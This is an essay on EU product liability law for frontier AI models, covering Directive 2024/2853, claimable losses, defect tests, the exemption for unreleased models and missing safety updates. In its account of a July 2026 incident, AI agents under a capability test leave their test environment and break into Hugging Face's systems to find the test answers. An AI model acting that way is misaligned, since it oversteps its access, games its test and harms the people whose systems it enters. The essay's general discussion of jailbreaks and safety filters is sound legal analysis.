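# Does EU product liability for software give frontier AI developers a reason to prevent severe harms?

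## The directive and the claim that liability makes developers careful

Under product liability law, manufacturers compensate the people their products injure. The European Union has had common rules on this since 1985, set out in a directive, which each member state must write into its own national law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) replaces those rules for products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems.

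The directive makes most software companies liable in a new way for fairly ordinary accidents. It could matter more for frontier developers, the companies that train and supply AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because their models might one day contribute to severe harm. Severe harm here means many deaths, or losses in the billions, from one event or chain of events. A developer that would have to pay for such an event has a reason to prevent it. It is much less clear whether a developer would have to pay, and whether the threat is strong enough to change how anyone designs a model.

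### What changed from 1985

The 1985 directive already imposed strict liability, which means liability without proof of carelessness. But there was some debate over whether its definition of "product" covered software, according to *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime*, a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

Article 4 of the new directive, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), ends that debate by including software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, one of the numbered explanations before the articles, software counts whether it is on a device, in the cloud or rented as a service. This matters for frontier models because they usually run on the developer's own servers and customers only send them requests, so a developer could otherwise have argued that it sold a service rather than a product. The definition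 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or bare source code, which may matter when the harm comes from a chatbot's words.

Recital 13 also treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. If a developer licenses its model to another company that builds an app around it, Article 8 makes the developer liable too if the model is defective and made the app defective. Most frontier developers are based outside the EU. For them, Article 8 makes the importer and the developer's authorised representative in the EU liable alongside the developer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It does cover such software if the supplier charges for it or, in most cases, takes users' personal data in exchange.

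Under the directive's "no-fault" liability, an injured person does not have to show that the developer was careless, but Article 10 still requires them to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer is therefore not liable for all the damage its model contributes to.

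The directive also ends the caps that the old regime allowed on what a manufacturer had to pay. Article 15 forbids contracts and national law from limiting liability towards the injured person, and recital 56 specifically rules out financial ceilings. A clause in a chatbot's terms of use that limits damages to the subscription price would have no effect on these claims.

### Dates and national laws

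The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing it. It covers products launched after 8 December 2026, as corrected in May by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). The version first published said "after 9 December 2026", as does the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. Under that wording, neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December 2026, because the 1985 rules continue only for products launched before that day.

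A model released in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules, with their doubt about whether software is covered. Later changes can bring an older product under the new regime, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Under recital 40, an update does this only if it is a "substantial modification", and the product then counts as newly supplied on the day of the update. Where product safety law sets no threshold, Article 4 has a two-part test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the risk. An update that gave a chatbot the power to act on other computers could well pass that test, but a routine bug fix would not. Frontier developers replace their models often enough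 that those released under the old rules should not matter for long.

Germany has passed its new product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reported that the Bundestag would vote on the government's bill on 8 October 2026. The bill passed that day, and the act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software maker's guide last updated on 4 December. At that point, Austria had no government bill before parliament, only a ministry draft on which consultation had closed in November.

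The most recent surveys of the other large states are some months old. In September, the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) reported that the Netherlands was on course to adopt its law in the autumn, that Italy and Poland had drafts, and that France had not published one. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, from around the middle of the year, described France as being at the stage of an interministerial working group and Spain as having made no known public progress. The smaller states of Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had already adopted their laws by August.

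The delay affects claimants because the directive does not apply directly in the member states (the law firm Covington, 2025). Someone injured in Spain would have to rely on existing Spanish law until a new act passed. The European Commission can take action against governments that are late. In September, it sent letters of formal notice about other directives, giving governments two months to respond (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). But the delay probably matters little for a frontier developer's incentives, because the developer typically releases one model across the whole Union, and an event large enough to count as severe would probably injure people in Germany too.

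Article 3 of the directive bars member states from adopting stricter or laxer product liability rules, apart from some listed exceptions. Claims on other grounds, such as negligence or breach of contract, remain available under national law.

### How paying for harm could prevent it

Article 1 states the directive's objective as a well-functioning internal market with a high level of protection for consumers and other natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies and public bodies). It does not mention deterrence. Recital 2 adds the fair apportionment of risk, and recital 3 includes a faster roll-out and uptake of new technologies, including AI, among the reform's hoped-for effects. The incentive mentioned in the recitals is an incentive to disclose evidence in court. When the Commission evaluates the directive, for the first time by December 2030, Article 20 requires it to report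 on costs and benefits, on other OECD countries and on the availability of insurance. Any requirement to assess whether products became safer is at most implicit in "benefits".

So any deterrent effect would be something of a by-product, which does not make it unlikely. The argument for deterrence is that a company that expects to pay for harm spends money to prevent it, as long as prevention costs less than the payments it avoids.

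A developer that cares only about money responds to the damages it expects to pay, which can be a small part of the harm. Suppose it expects a certain flaw to cost it €10 million in damages over the life of a model. It will make a fix that costs €2 million, but if the fix costs €30 million, it will release the model with the flaw and pay the damages. Now suppose the flaw does €100 million of harm, but the developer pays only €10 million of that. It still will not make the €30 million fix, although society would be €70 million better off with it.

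Strict liability gives the developer, which knows the model best, a reason to look for precautions that a judge would not think of. A developer has little reason to do so under a fault rule, because it pays nothing for the remaining harm once it has taken the precautions a judge considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm too. This is a serious advantage with a technology that outsiders understand poorly. The directive provides only part of this advantage, because a claimant has to prove a defect, and a court deciding whether a model was defective will often end up judging the developer's design choices, as it would under a fault rule.

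For the expected bill to keep pace with the harm, several conditions have to hold:

- The loss must be of a kind that the law allows somebody to claim.
- Claimants must be able to prove their case, and to do so before time runs out.
- The court must attribute the harm to the developer, even if a criminal or a careless customer also contributed.
- The developer or its insurer must have the money.
- The people who make design choices must foresee all this when they make them, perhaps years before any judgment.

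Each condition needs testing in turn, because the developer will pay less if any one of them fails, even if the others hold. For example, even a rich developer does not have to pay for a loss that the law does not recognise.

### Regulation before harm

The EU also regulates these models in advance through the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a set of risk-based rules for those who develop and deploy AI (European Commission, *AI Act*). For the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. A code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. One of its commitments, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI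 Code of Practice* (2026), requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, from requesting information to imposing fines, began on 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. A provider can breach these duties even if its model has never hurt anyone, and victims receive nothing from the fines, whereas product liability applies only once somebody is hurt and compensates that person.

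### Three cases

Three imagined cases make it easier to see where the conditions hold.

In **the chatbot case**, one consumer dies or is injured after long use of a chatbot. This is a familiar kind of product liability claim, with a single victim who was using the product. Article 6 covers both bodily harm and medically recognised damage to psychological health.

In **the pathogen case**, an attacker uses a model to help cause an outbreak that kills 10,000 people in the EU. This is misuse harm, which is harm a person causes by using a model for a harmful purpose. Almost none of the victims have ever used the product, and the developer is connected to their deaths only through a criminal's actions.

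In **the agent case**, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) acts outside its instructions and disables hospital and business networks. Some patients die, and companies lose a great deal of money. This is misalignment harm, meaning harm from a system that acts against the intentions of both its developer and its user. There was a small precedent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

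### Two views of the directive

On the hopeful view, uncapped liability gives developers a reason to prevent the worst outcomes in particular, because those would cost them the most. Article 6 allows claims for death whether a kettle or a virus caused it, and the directive sets no limit on the number of victims. At €100,000 per death, a figure chosen only for illustration, the pathogen case comes to €1 billion. Several provisions seem well suited to frontier AI. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Under Article 13, the manufacturer of a defective product cannot reduce its liability by pointing to what a third party did. Victims can also sue without waiting for a regulator to find the staff or the political will to act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament,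 illustrated the underlying principle by saying that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, the manufacturer pays and nobody calls the charger innovative.

The sceptical view is that legislators built this regime for consumer injuries and that it barely covers anything larger. Only natural persons can suffer damage that counts, so the directive excludes most of the commercial loss in the agent case. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The examples in the recitals include a smart fridge, a smoke alarm and a glass bottle that explodes. Some of the changes concern quite small claims; in Austria, Januschewsky notes, a €500 deductible on property damage disappears. Nuclear accidents are the only kind of catastrophe with a specific exclusion, which applies wherever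 international conventions already cover them. A sceptic can fairly take that as a sign that legislators never intended ordinary product liability to deal with disasters.

Recent politics gives the sceptics some support. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission formally withdrew its 2022 proposal for a separate AI liability directive on 6 October 2025, so the EU now has no general liability regime specific to AI. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new legislation. Van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development too, where the current rules leave a gap. Under Article 11 of the product liability directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This exemption may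 well cover an agent that breaks out of a developer's laboratory before release. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Stanciuc also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

None of this refutes the hopeful view, because a law's effects don't depend only on what legislators had in mind. Recitals about fridges would do little to protect a developer facing 10,000 claims for wrongful death. Equally, the lack of a cap on liability does not deter developers if the claims never reach judgment or the company cannot pay them. The two sides largely agree about the chatbot case but disagree about the pathogen and agent cases, starting with which of the people and organisations harmed have a claim at all.

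## Which losses from a severe AI harm can be claimed

The directive gives individuals a right to compensation for physical and mental harm and for damage to their private property and private data. It does not cover most of what businesses and governments lose in a disaster. A developer's liability under the directive may therefore rise with the number of people hurt, but it will exclude much of the economic damage.

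### Who can claim

Article 5 of the directive gives a right to compensation to "any natural person who suffers damage caused by a defective product". The claimant need not have bought the product, used it or accepted its terms. This matters for severe harm because nearly everyone who dies in the pathogen case is a stranger to the developer. In the agent case, a hospital patient who has never heard of the agent's maker has the same right as a paying subscriber.

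If the injured person dies, whoever succeeds to their rights, normally the heirs, can bring the claim. Relatives may also have losses of their own, such as the income a parent used to bring home. Recital 27 calls these relatives indirect victims, and they can claim only as far as national law allows. Families in different member states could therefore have different claims for the same loss.

Article 5 also allows claims by anyone who is "subrogated", meaning that they have taken over the injured person's right, usually by paying for the loss. A health insurer that paid for a patient's intensive care could recover the money from the developer, even though the insurer is a company, if the law or the insurance contract transfers the claim. In an outbreak, such claims could be a large part of what the developer owes, since many European patients pay little of the cost of their own treatment.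 But the insurer can recover only what the patient could have claimed, so it cannot add the cost of extra staff it hired to deal with the outbreak.

### What counts as damage

Article 6 contains a closed list of the losses that can be claimed, starting with death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. Recital 21 describes this psychological damage as certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy. A survivor who develops post-traumatic stress disorder could qualify, but someone who spent six months frightened of catching a disease probably could not.

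A person who has suffered one of the listed kinds of damage can recover all the material losses that result from it, such as medical expenses and lost income. For example, a waiter who catches the disease and misses three months of work can claim the lost wages. If the restaurant closes, its healthy waiters cannot claim the wages they lose, because the loss does not result from injury to them or damage to their property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and under recital 24 it does not by itself trigger liability. In a serious outbreak, closures could easily put more waiters out of work than illness would.

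The list also includes property, except property used exclusively for work, so a laptop used for both work and films is covered. The rule for data is stricter, because any professional use excludes them. If an AI agent wrecks a freelance photographer's laptop, the photographer can claim for the machine and the family photographs on it, but not for the clients' photographs. The photographer may recover nothing for the family photographs if a free backup exists.

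The legislators' stated reason for the stricter data rule was the risk of "litigation in an excessive number of cases". That concern is understandable for the courts, but the rule is a problem for deterrence. Under it, a developer pays nothing when its agent corrupts files on work computers, whether the agent affects ten computers or ten million.

Some severe harms may produce no claimable damage. If a model helps someone falsify an election, the harm to a country's institutions could be enormous, but nobody has a claim under Article 6 unless the fraud also injures people or destroys their property or private data. Privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves either.

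### The cap and the size of awards

*Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985) allowed member states to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap could not be lower than €70 million (European Commission, 2000). The phrase "identical items with the same defect" describes copies of an AI model well.

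If the whole pathogen case had fallen under the law of one state with the lowest permitted cap, and that cap had applied to software, the families of 10,000 people would have shared €70 million, or €7,000 per death. At an illustrative €100,000 per death, the developer's liability would have stopped growing after the 700th death. The developer would have had no financial reason under this law to prevent the other 9,300.

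Article 15 of the new directive forbids such caps. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, noted in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the German bill would remove both the ceiling for personal injury and the deductible for property damage, and it expected these and other changes to increase the financial burden on manufacturers. Removing the deductible could matter more than it seems if a failure does a little damage to each of many people. If an agent destroyed €300 worth of private property in each of a million homes, the total would be €300 million, and a deductible of €500 per claimant would make none of it recoverable.

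But removing the ceiling doesn't raise what any one family receives. Recital 23 calls for "full and proper compensation" for material losses and leaves the rules for calculating it to the member states. Claimants can recover compensation for non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, only to the extent that national law provides for it.

A developer can owe little for a death under rules of this kind. If a retired person who lives alone dies quickly, the material losses may be little more than a funeral and a short hospital stay. A younger person who survives but needs care for decades can cost the developer far more. The developer might therefore owe a modest amount for an outbreak that mainly killed old people, unless national law required substantial compensation for the relatives' grief or for the loss of life itself.

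The total for the pathogen case depends heavily on these national rules. For 10,000 deaths, it would be €200 million at €20,000 per death and €5 billion at €500,000 per death. Neither amount per death is any country's actual tariff, but both are compatible with the directive, which has no cap. To estimate what it might owe, a developer has to check the law of each country where people could die.

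The directive does not provide for punitive damages, which are payments above the victim's loss that a court imposes to punish the defendant and deter others. Articles 5 and 6 give a right to compensation for losses. Member states set the rules for calculating that compensation, but a claimant would struggle to present a punishment as part of the calculation. The absence of punitive damages matters because a court could, in principle, use them to make up for some of the many losses missing from the list, by ordering the developer to pay more than the claimants lost.

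### Older models, internal models and victims abroad

A loss on the list can be claimed only if the directive applies to the model that caused it, and the directive does not cover models released before 9 December 2026. This gap should close quickly for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch them off. It could last much longer for models that people can download, since an attacker who saved a copy in 2026 could still use it in 2032.

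A substantial modification can bring an older model under the new rules, but where product safety law sets no threshold, a change does not count as one if the manufacturer foresaw it in its first risk assessment. A developer could try to exploit this by listing every ability it might later add, then arguing that no update was unforeseen. But the assessment would then also record the dangers the developer knew about, which would greatly help a claimant trying to prove carelessness under national law.

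Customers can also bring an old model under the new rules by substantially modifying it. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A company that downloads an old model, removes its safety training and sells the result in 2027 would be liable as if it had built the model.

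Losses caused by models that a developer has not released are harder to claim, because Article 11 exempts manufacturers from liability for products they neither placed on the market nor put into service. "Placing on the market" means the first commercial supply of a product in the EU. "Putting into service" means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody had already placed it on the market. Recital 26 gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that can be put into service in this way.

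These definitions may cover some internal use. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product "for their own use", so a developer can still be a manufacturer if it has no customers for the model. If its staff in an EU office use an unreleased model to write commercial software, the developer has arguably put the model into service. If they only test the model, it is less clear that they are using it in the course of a commercial activity. If all the work happens in California, the developer can argue that the model was not used in the EU. A claimant might reply that an agent operating inside a European computer network is in use in Europe, but the definition is unclear on this point.

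The same definitions create a gap for models that a developer launches outside the EU first. If a developer supplies a model only in the United States, and an attacker there uses it to start an outbreak that reaches Europe, the European victims have suffered damage of a kind that the law covers. But the developer can avoid liability by showing that it never supplied the model on the EU market.

The text of Article 5 covers victims outside the EU, since "any natural person" need not be a citizen or resident of a member state. But the directive works through national laws, and it has no rule of its own on which country's law governs a cross-border injury. If someone who lives in Brazil catches the disease and dies there, a court may well apply Brazilian law. An outbreak that killed 10,000 people in the EU would probably kill many more elsewhere, and the directive might add nothing to what the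 developer has to pay for those deaths.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows how these limits combine. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual restraints reduced. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. Cameron (2026) described the incident as an agent running amok during a security test.

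The intruders gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. On 16 July, it was still assessing whether they had reached customer or partner data.

The new directive cannot apply to models that were in use only before 9 December 2026. If the same thing happened in 2027 with newer models, three facts about the incident could each hinder a claim, though not all in the same way.

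The claim fails simply because Hugging Face is a company. Article 5 gives it no right of its own to compensation, however large its losses and however clear the defect. The company would bear the costs of investigating the intrusion and rebuilding the affected machines unless some other law allowed it to recover them.

The data were professional, which rules out a claim for the data but not for other kinds of damage. If the intrusion had also stopped a medical device and killed a patient, the patient's heirs could still claim for the death. Even if the data in the actual incident had been private, a claim might have failed, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, not unauthorised access to them. OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read. A private person who owned one of those two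 accounts would have satisfied Article 5 but would still have needed to suffer a type of damage listed in Article 6.

The models were under internal test, which probably defeats a claim over the prototype, at least if OpenAI could show that it had not put the model into service in the EU. The outcome for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. If a developer already supplies a model to European customers, it cannot easily say that it never placed that model on the market. It could still argue that the version in the test, with its restraints reduced, was a different product from the one it sold. The claimant would answer that the developer chose to remove the restraints and should not benefit from that choice. This argument has some moral appeal, but the exemption depends on whether the product was on the market, not on who was to blame.

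For severe harm, the testing exemption is the most worrying of the three. An escaped agent that killed thousands of people would leave many people with claimable losses, so the exclusion of companies and professional data would not protect the developer from their claims. The testing exemption still might, and it could apply to the developer's most capable model when the developer knows least about how that model behaves.

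### Losses in the three cases

If the model was on the EU market after 8 December 2026 and a defect in it caused the harm, the losses divide roughly as follows.

| Case | Claimable under the directive | Not claimable under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Death or injury; diagnosed psychological harm; medical and funeral costs; lost income; relatives' own losses where national law allows | Distress or dependence without a recognised injury; breaches of privacy; money lost by following bad advice |
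| Pathogen | Deaths and illness in the EU, including those of people who never used the model; treatment costs that insurers have taken over; lost income of people who fell ill | Income that healthy people lose; business closures; government spending on the emergency response; lost schooling; probably many deaths outside the EU |
| Agent | Deaths and injuries of patients; damaged private or mixed-use property; destroyed private data | Companies' lost sales and repair costs; hospitals' own financial losses; professional data; wages of uninjured staff |

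In the chatbot case, the directive covers most of the serious loss. In the pathogen case, it covers the worst part of the harm, though the amount depends on national law. The gap between compensation and harm is largest in the agent case. If 20 patients die and businesses lose €3 billion, the developer owes compensation for the deaths and for any damage to private property or data, but the directive does not cover the €3 billion.

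The directive therefore gives a developer some reason to keep its agents from interfering with medical equipment, but much less reason to stop them from bringing down a payroll system or a port. One precaution, such as better monitoring of an agent that can break into networks, may prevent both kinds of failure. But when the developer decides how much to spend on monitoring, only harm to patients adds to its expected liability under the directive.

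### What could fill the gaps

A company that cannot use the directive may still sue under national law for negligence or breach of contract. Hugging Face could argue, for example, that OpenAI ran its tests carelessly. Hugging Face would have to prove this, and developers hold much of the evidence about their own tests. National laws also differ in how far they allow claims for purely financial loss.

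Businesses that bought the agent have a contract with its supplier, but the contract may limit the supplier's liability. Article 15 bans such limits only for claims that injured people bring under the directive, so the ban doesn't cover a commercial customer's claim for lost profits.

Some national rules impose strict liability for particular dangers, such as the rules mentioned in Recital 9 that make operators liable for damage from genetically engineered organisms. These might apply in the pathogen case, but the natural defendant would be whoever handled the organism, who is unlikely to have enough money to compensate for 10,000 deaths. People whose personal data leak can also claim under data protection law, even though a leak is not damage under the directive. That could help a private customer of a hacked company, but it would not compensate the company for its downtime.

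The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made some of the fault-based claims easier. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Commission meant it to address the difficulties victims of AI-related damage have in making claims, and designed it to work alongside the member states' fault-based rules. For losses the product liability directive leaves out, claimants would still have had to rely on fault rather than strict liability. These claims now depend on national law alone.

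Stanciuc presents the proposal's withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In the parliamentary debate of 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela instead held national governments responsible. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he told members the Commission had supported the proposal but that there was "big reluctance by the Council", where those governments sit, and no agreement in prospect. Both explanations could be true, but if Síkela's is right, a new proposal would face the same obstacle unless governments have changed their minds since the Hugging Face incident.

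Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its legal affairs committee rejected the idea on 3 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. A study that Parliament published in July 2025 went further than the withdrawn proposal. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* explains that the study found neither the product liability directive nor the AI Liability Directive dealt adequately with the risks of high-risk AI systems, and called for a separate strict liability regime for them. The AI Act's "high-risk" category is distinct from its "systemic risk" category for the most capable general-purpose models, so a regime for high-risk systems might not cover every frontier model.

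In the October debate, Socialists and Greens argued that existing laws do too little to help victims. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring the proposal back. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview with Tech Policy Press that the Act's fines don't compensate victims. He also said that fault and causation are especially hard to prove when an AI system makes its own decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, cited reports of agents escaping from their test environments as a reason for stronger safeguards. His argument supports van Sparrentak's call for an act covering testing and development.

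On the other side, Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, and that Europe must lead in building AI if it wants to shape the rules. She considers the AI Act sufficient and has support in the Commission. According to Jahangir, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president, insisted at a summit in Dublin that month that the Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Síkela added that the AI Act and the product liability directive already cover certain aspects of liability.

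The disagreement only roughly follows party lines. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* lists Axel Voss, a German conservative, as the member in charge of the withdrawn proposal. In October, he called for an international inspection regime, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, with liability requirements and mandatory testing before release. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak all see gaps in the law after the recent incidents, and that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that can cause harm.

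Kokalari's point about competitiveness is weaker for finished products than for development, because product liability also applies to American and Chinese developers when they sell in the EU. But a law that covered only tests carried out in the EU would burden European laboratories and miss most frontier developers. To avoid that, a testing law would have to apply wherever the harm occurred, including when the model had never left a laboratory in California.

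Benifei is right that fines do not compensate victims, but a developer may still take precautions because it fears a fine or a regulator's order under the AI Act. The stronger argument for a new act is that the product liability directive does not make developers liable for specific losses. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing and development would deal with one of the gaps that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Hugging Face itself would still have no claim under the new act unless it also allowed companies to claim.

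## When a frontier model counts as defective

A family whose type of loss the directive covers receives compensation only if a defect in the product caused the loss. A dangerous model is not necessarily defective, just as most kitchen knives are dangerous but not defective.

### The test in Article 7

Under the 1985 test, as stated in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021), a product was defective if it did not provide the safety that a person was entitled to expect. Courts had to consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, its reasonably expected use, and when it went into circulation.

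Article 7 of the new directive keeps this test and adds an alternative, under which a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. The list of named circumstances has grown from three to nine, and courts can still consider others.

Under recital 30, courts assess safety by the expectations of the public at large, not those of the particular victim. This suits severe harm, because most of the people who die in the pathogen case never saw the product's instructions. Because the test is the safety people are "entitled" to expect, a court decides how much they may demand, which can differ from how much they think they are getting. If most Europeans came to assume that anyone can trick a chatbot, that should not by itself lower the standard.

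Reasonably foreseeable use is one of the nine circumstances. Under recital 31, it includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the behaviour of children or of a machine operator who loses concentration. A developer cannot make an unsafe model legally safe by warning of everything that might go wrong.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Frontier models mostly do not retrain themselves while people use them, but developers give them memory, new tools and updates. Courts must also consider the product's foreseeable interaction with other products, which matters for an agent that works through other companies' software.

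A court judges a product such as a kettle by the safety people could expect when it went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after that, the court uses the expectations at the time that control ends, and under Article 4 the ability to supply updates counts as control. The law firm Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) describes this as the end of the "factory gate principle" for digital products. A model that a developer launches in 2027 and still runs on its own servers in 2030 will probably have to meet the safety expectations of 2030.

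Finally, courts must consider product safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, and any recalls or similar interventions. Under recital 34, such an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of defect, so a developer can withdraw a model without conceding a lawsuit.

This leaves judges much to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, the European Parliament study that called for a separate strict liability regime, Bertolini (2025) argues that the 1985 rules brought back fault-based reasoning "under the guise of strict liability", and that the reform left their basic limitations in place. The criticism seems fair for AI models, because courts will often be judging design choices.

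### Safeguards that users can get around

Users jailbreak a model when they find a wording that makes it comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. In the chatbot case, a user in distress might say that a question about overdoses is for a novel. Doing so is lawful and easy to predict, so a court would probably treat it as foreseeable use.

The pathogen case is harder for claimants. Under recital 46, reasonably foreseeable use includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and building a biological weapon is not lawful. A developer will argue that a model isn't defective just because a terrorist can abuse it, as a van isn't defective just because someone can drive it into a crowd.

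Claimants have a good reply, because Recital 46 explains a presumption about obvious malfunctions, whereas Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances. The directive also accepts that a product can be defective because a cybersecurity vulnerability makes it less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Under Recital 55, the manufacturer remains liable when a third party exploits such a vulnerability, even though hacking is usually unlawful. A jailbreak looks a lot like that kind of exploit.

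Under Article 7, courts must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. Recital 33 gives smoke alarms as an example. Claimants could argue that the rule covers the separate filters that some developers run alongside a model to block requests about weapons, since those filters have no other purpose.

Even if the claimants win this argument, the court has to decide how strong the safeguards should have been. A filter that stops 99.9% of dangerous requests still lets through 1,000 in every million. That might be acceptable for insults but not for instructions that could start an epidemic.

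The court could compare the model with its rivals. Under Article 7, a better product on the market cannot be the sole reason for finding a defect, but it can show that better safeguards were feasible. If every rival resisted a well-known jailbreak and this model did not, the comparison would weigh heavily against the developer. A developer should also not escape liability by showing that all its rivals were just as weak, because the test is what the public may expect, not what the industry usually does.

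The developer's own published safety framework could be a more precise standard. These documents set out the dangers a developer tests for and the safeguards it promises. The code of practice under the AI Act calls them Safety and Security Frameworks, according to the European Commission report on the code. If a developer promises not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards, and then skips that test, claimants can quote the promise. But a detailed promise creates more legal exposure than a vague one, so a cautious legal department may prefer to keep promises vague.

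The AI Act itself gives the court less to measure a model against, because the Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks does not set an acceptable rate of jailbreaks. A claimant could use the duty to criticise a developer that ignored the problem, but it would help little against one that tried hard and failed.

### A model that acts on goals nobody gave it

A defect should be easier to establish in the agent case. People don't expect a system told to tidy an appointments calendar to disable the hospital's network. Recital 32 describes a "legitimate expectation" that manufacturers design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. A court might even treat the event as an obvious malfunction, like the exploding bottle in recital 46, and presume a defect.

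A malfunction is less obvious if the agent pursued its goal by means that nobody approved, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. The developer might say that its product was carrying out the task too thoroughly, not malfunctioning. Whether the behaviour counts as a malfunction matters for the presumption of defectiveness, but it should matter less for whether the product is actually defective, because the public is entitled to be safe from both malfunctions and overly thorough agents.

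The adopted product liability rules also leave a developer little room to argue that a model's behaviour was beyond its control. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions one reading of the proposed rules on which a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning would be beyond the manufacturer's control. However, Article 4 of the adopted text defines control by what the manufacturer does, authorises or can update, rather than by what it can predict. Article 11 removes the defence that a defect arose after release if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control.

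In a case like this, comparing developers' precautions would be more useful than comparing their models. If an agent acts this way once in ten million tasks, there may not be enough data to show that a rival is safer. But if other developers limited their agents' access to medical networks, recorded every action and could stop an agent at once, a court could ask why this developer had not taken the same precautions.

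In its safety framework, the developer may have promised to monitor the model or to delay its release if it had certain abilities. If the evaluation that the AI Act requires revealed the harmful behaviour and the developer released the model unchanged, the claimant hardly needs to compare the developer with others.

These standards are weaker for a model that has not been released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Even if a claimant got past the directive's exemption for unreleased products, the Act's duties might not apply.

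### Missing safety updates

Suppose a model is in its sixth month on the market when researchers publish a way to defeat its safeguards, and the developer takes two months to respond. Under Article 11, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model was safe on the day of release if the defect is a lack of updates that were necessary to maintain safety and that the developer could have supplied.

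Recital 51 describes this rule in terms of cybersecurity, which would clearly include a vulnerability that let attackers take over an agent. The article itself refers to safety generally, so it could also cover a new jailbreak. The recital adds that the directive does not require developers to provide updates. In practice this may not help them much, since they can be liable for harm that results from not providing updates. Freshfields calls the result a de facto obligation to keep up with current safety standards.

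A developer that hosts its model is exposed to liability because it can change the safeguards for every user at once, and no user can refuse the change. If the model runs on other people's computers, the developer may be unable to update it. Even if the developer supplies an update, recital 51 excludes liability when the owner does not install it. That exception makes sense when the owner is careless, but is less satisfactory when the owner is an attacker who kept the unsafe version on purpose.

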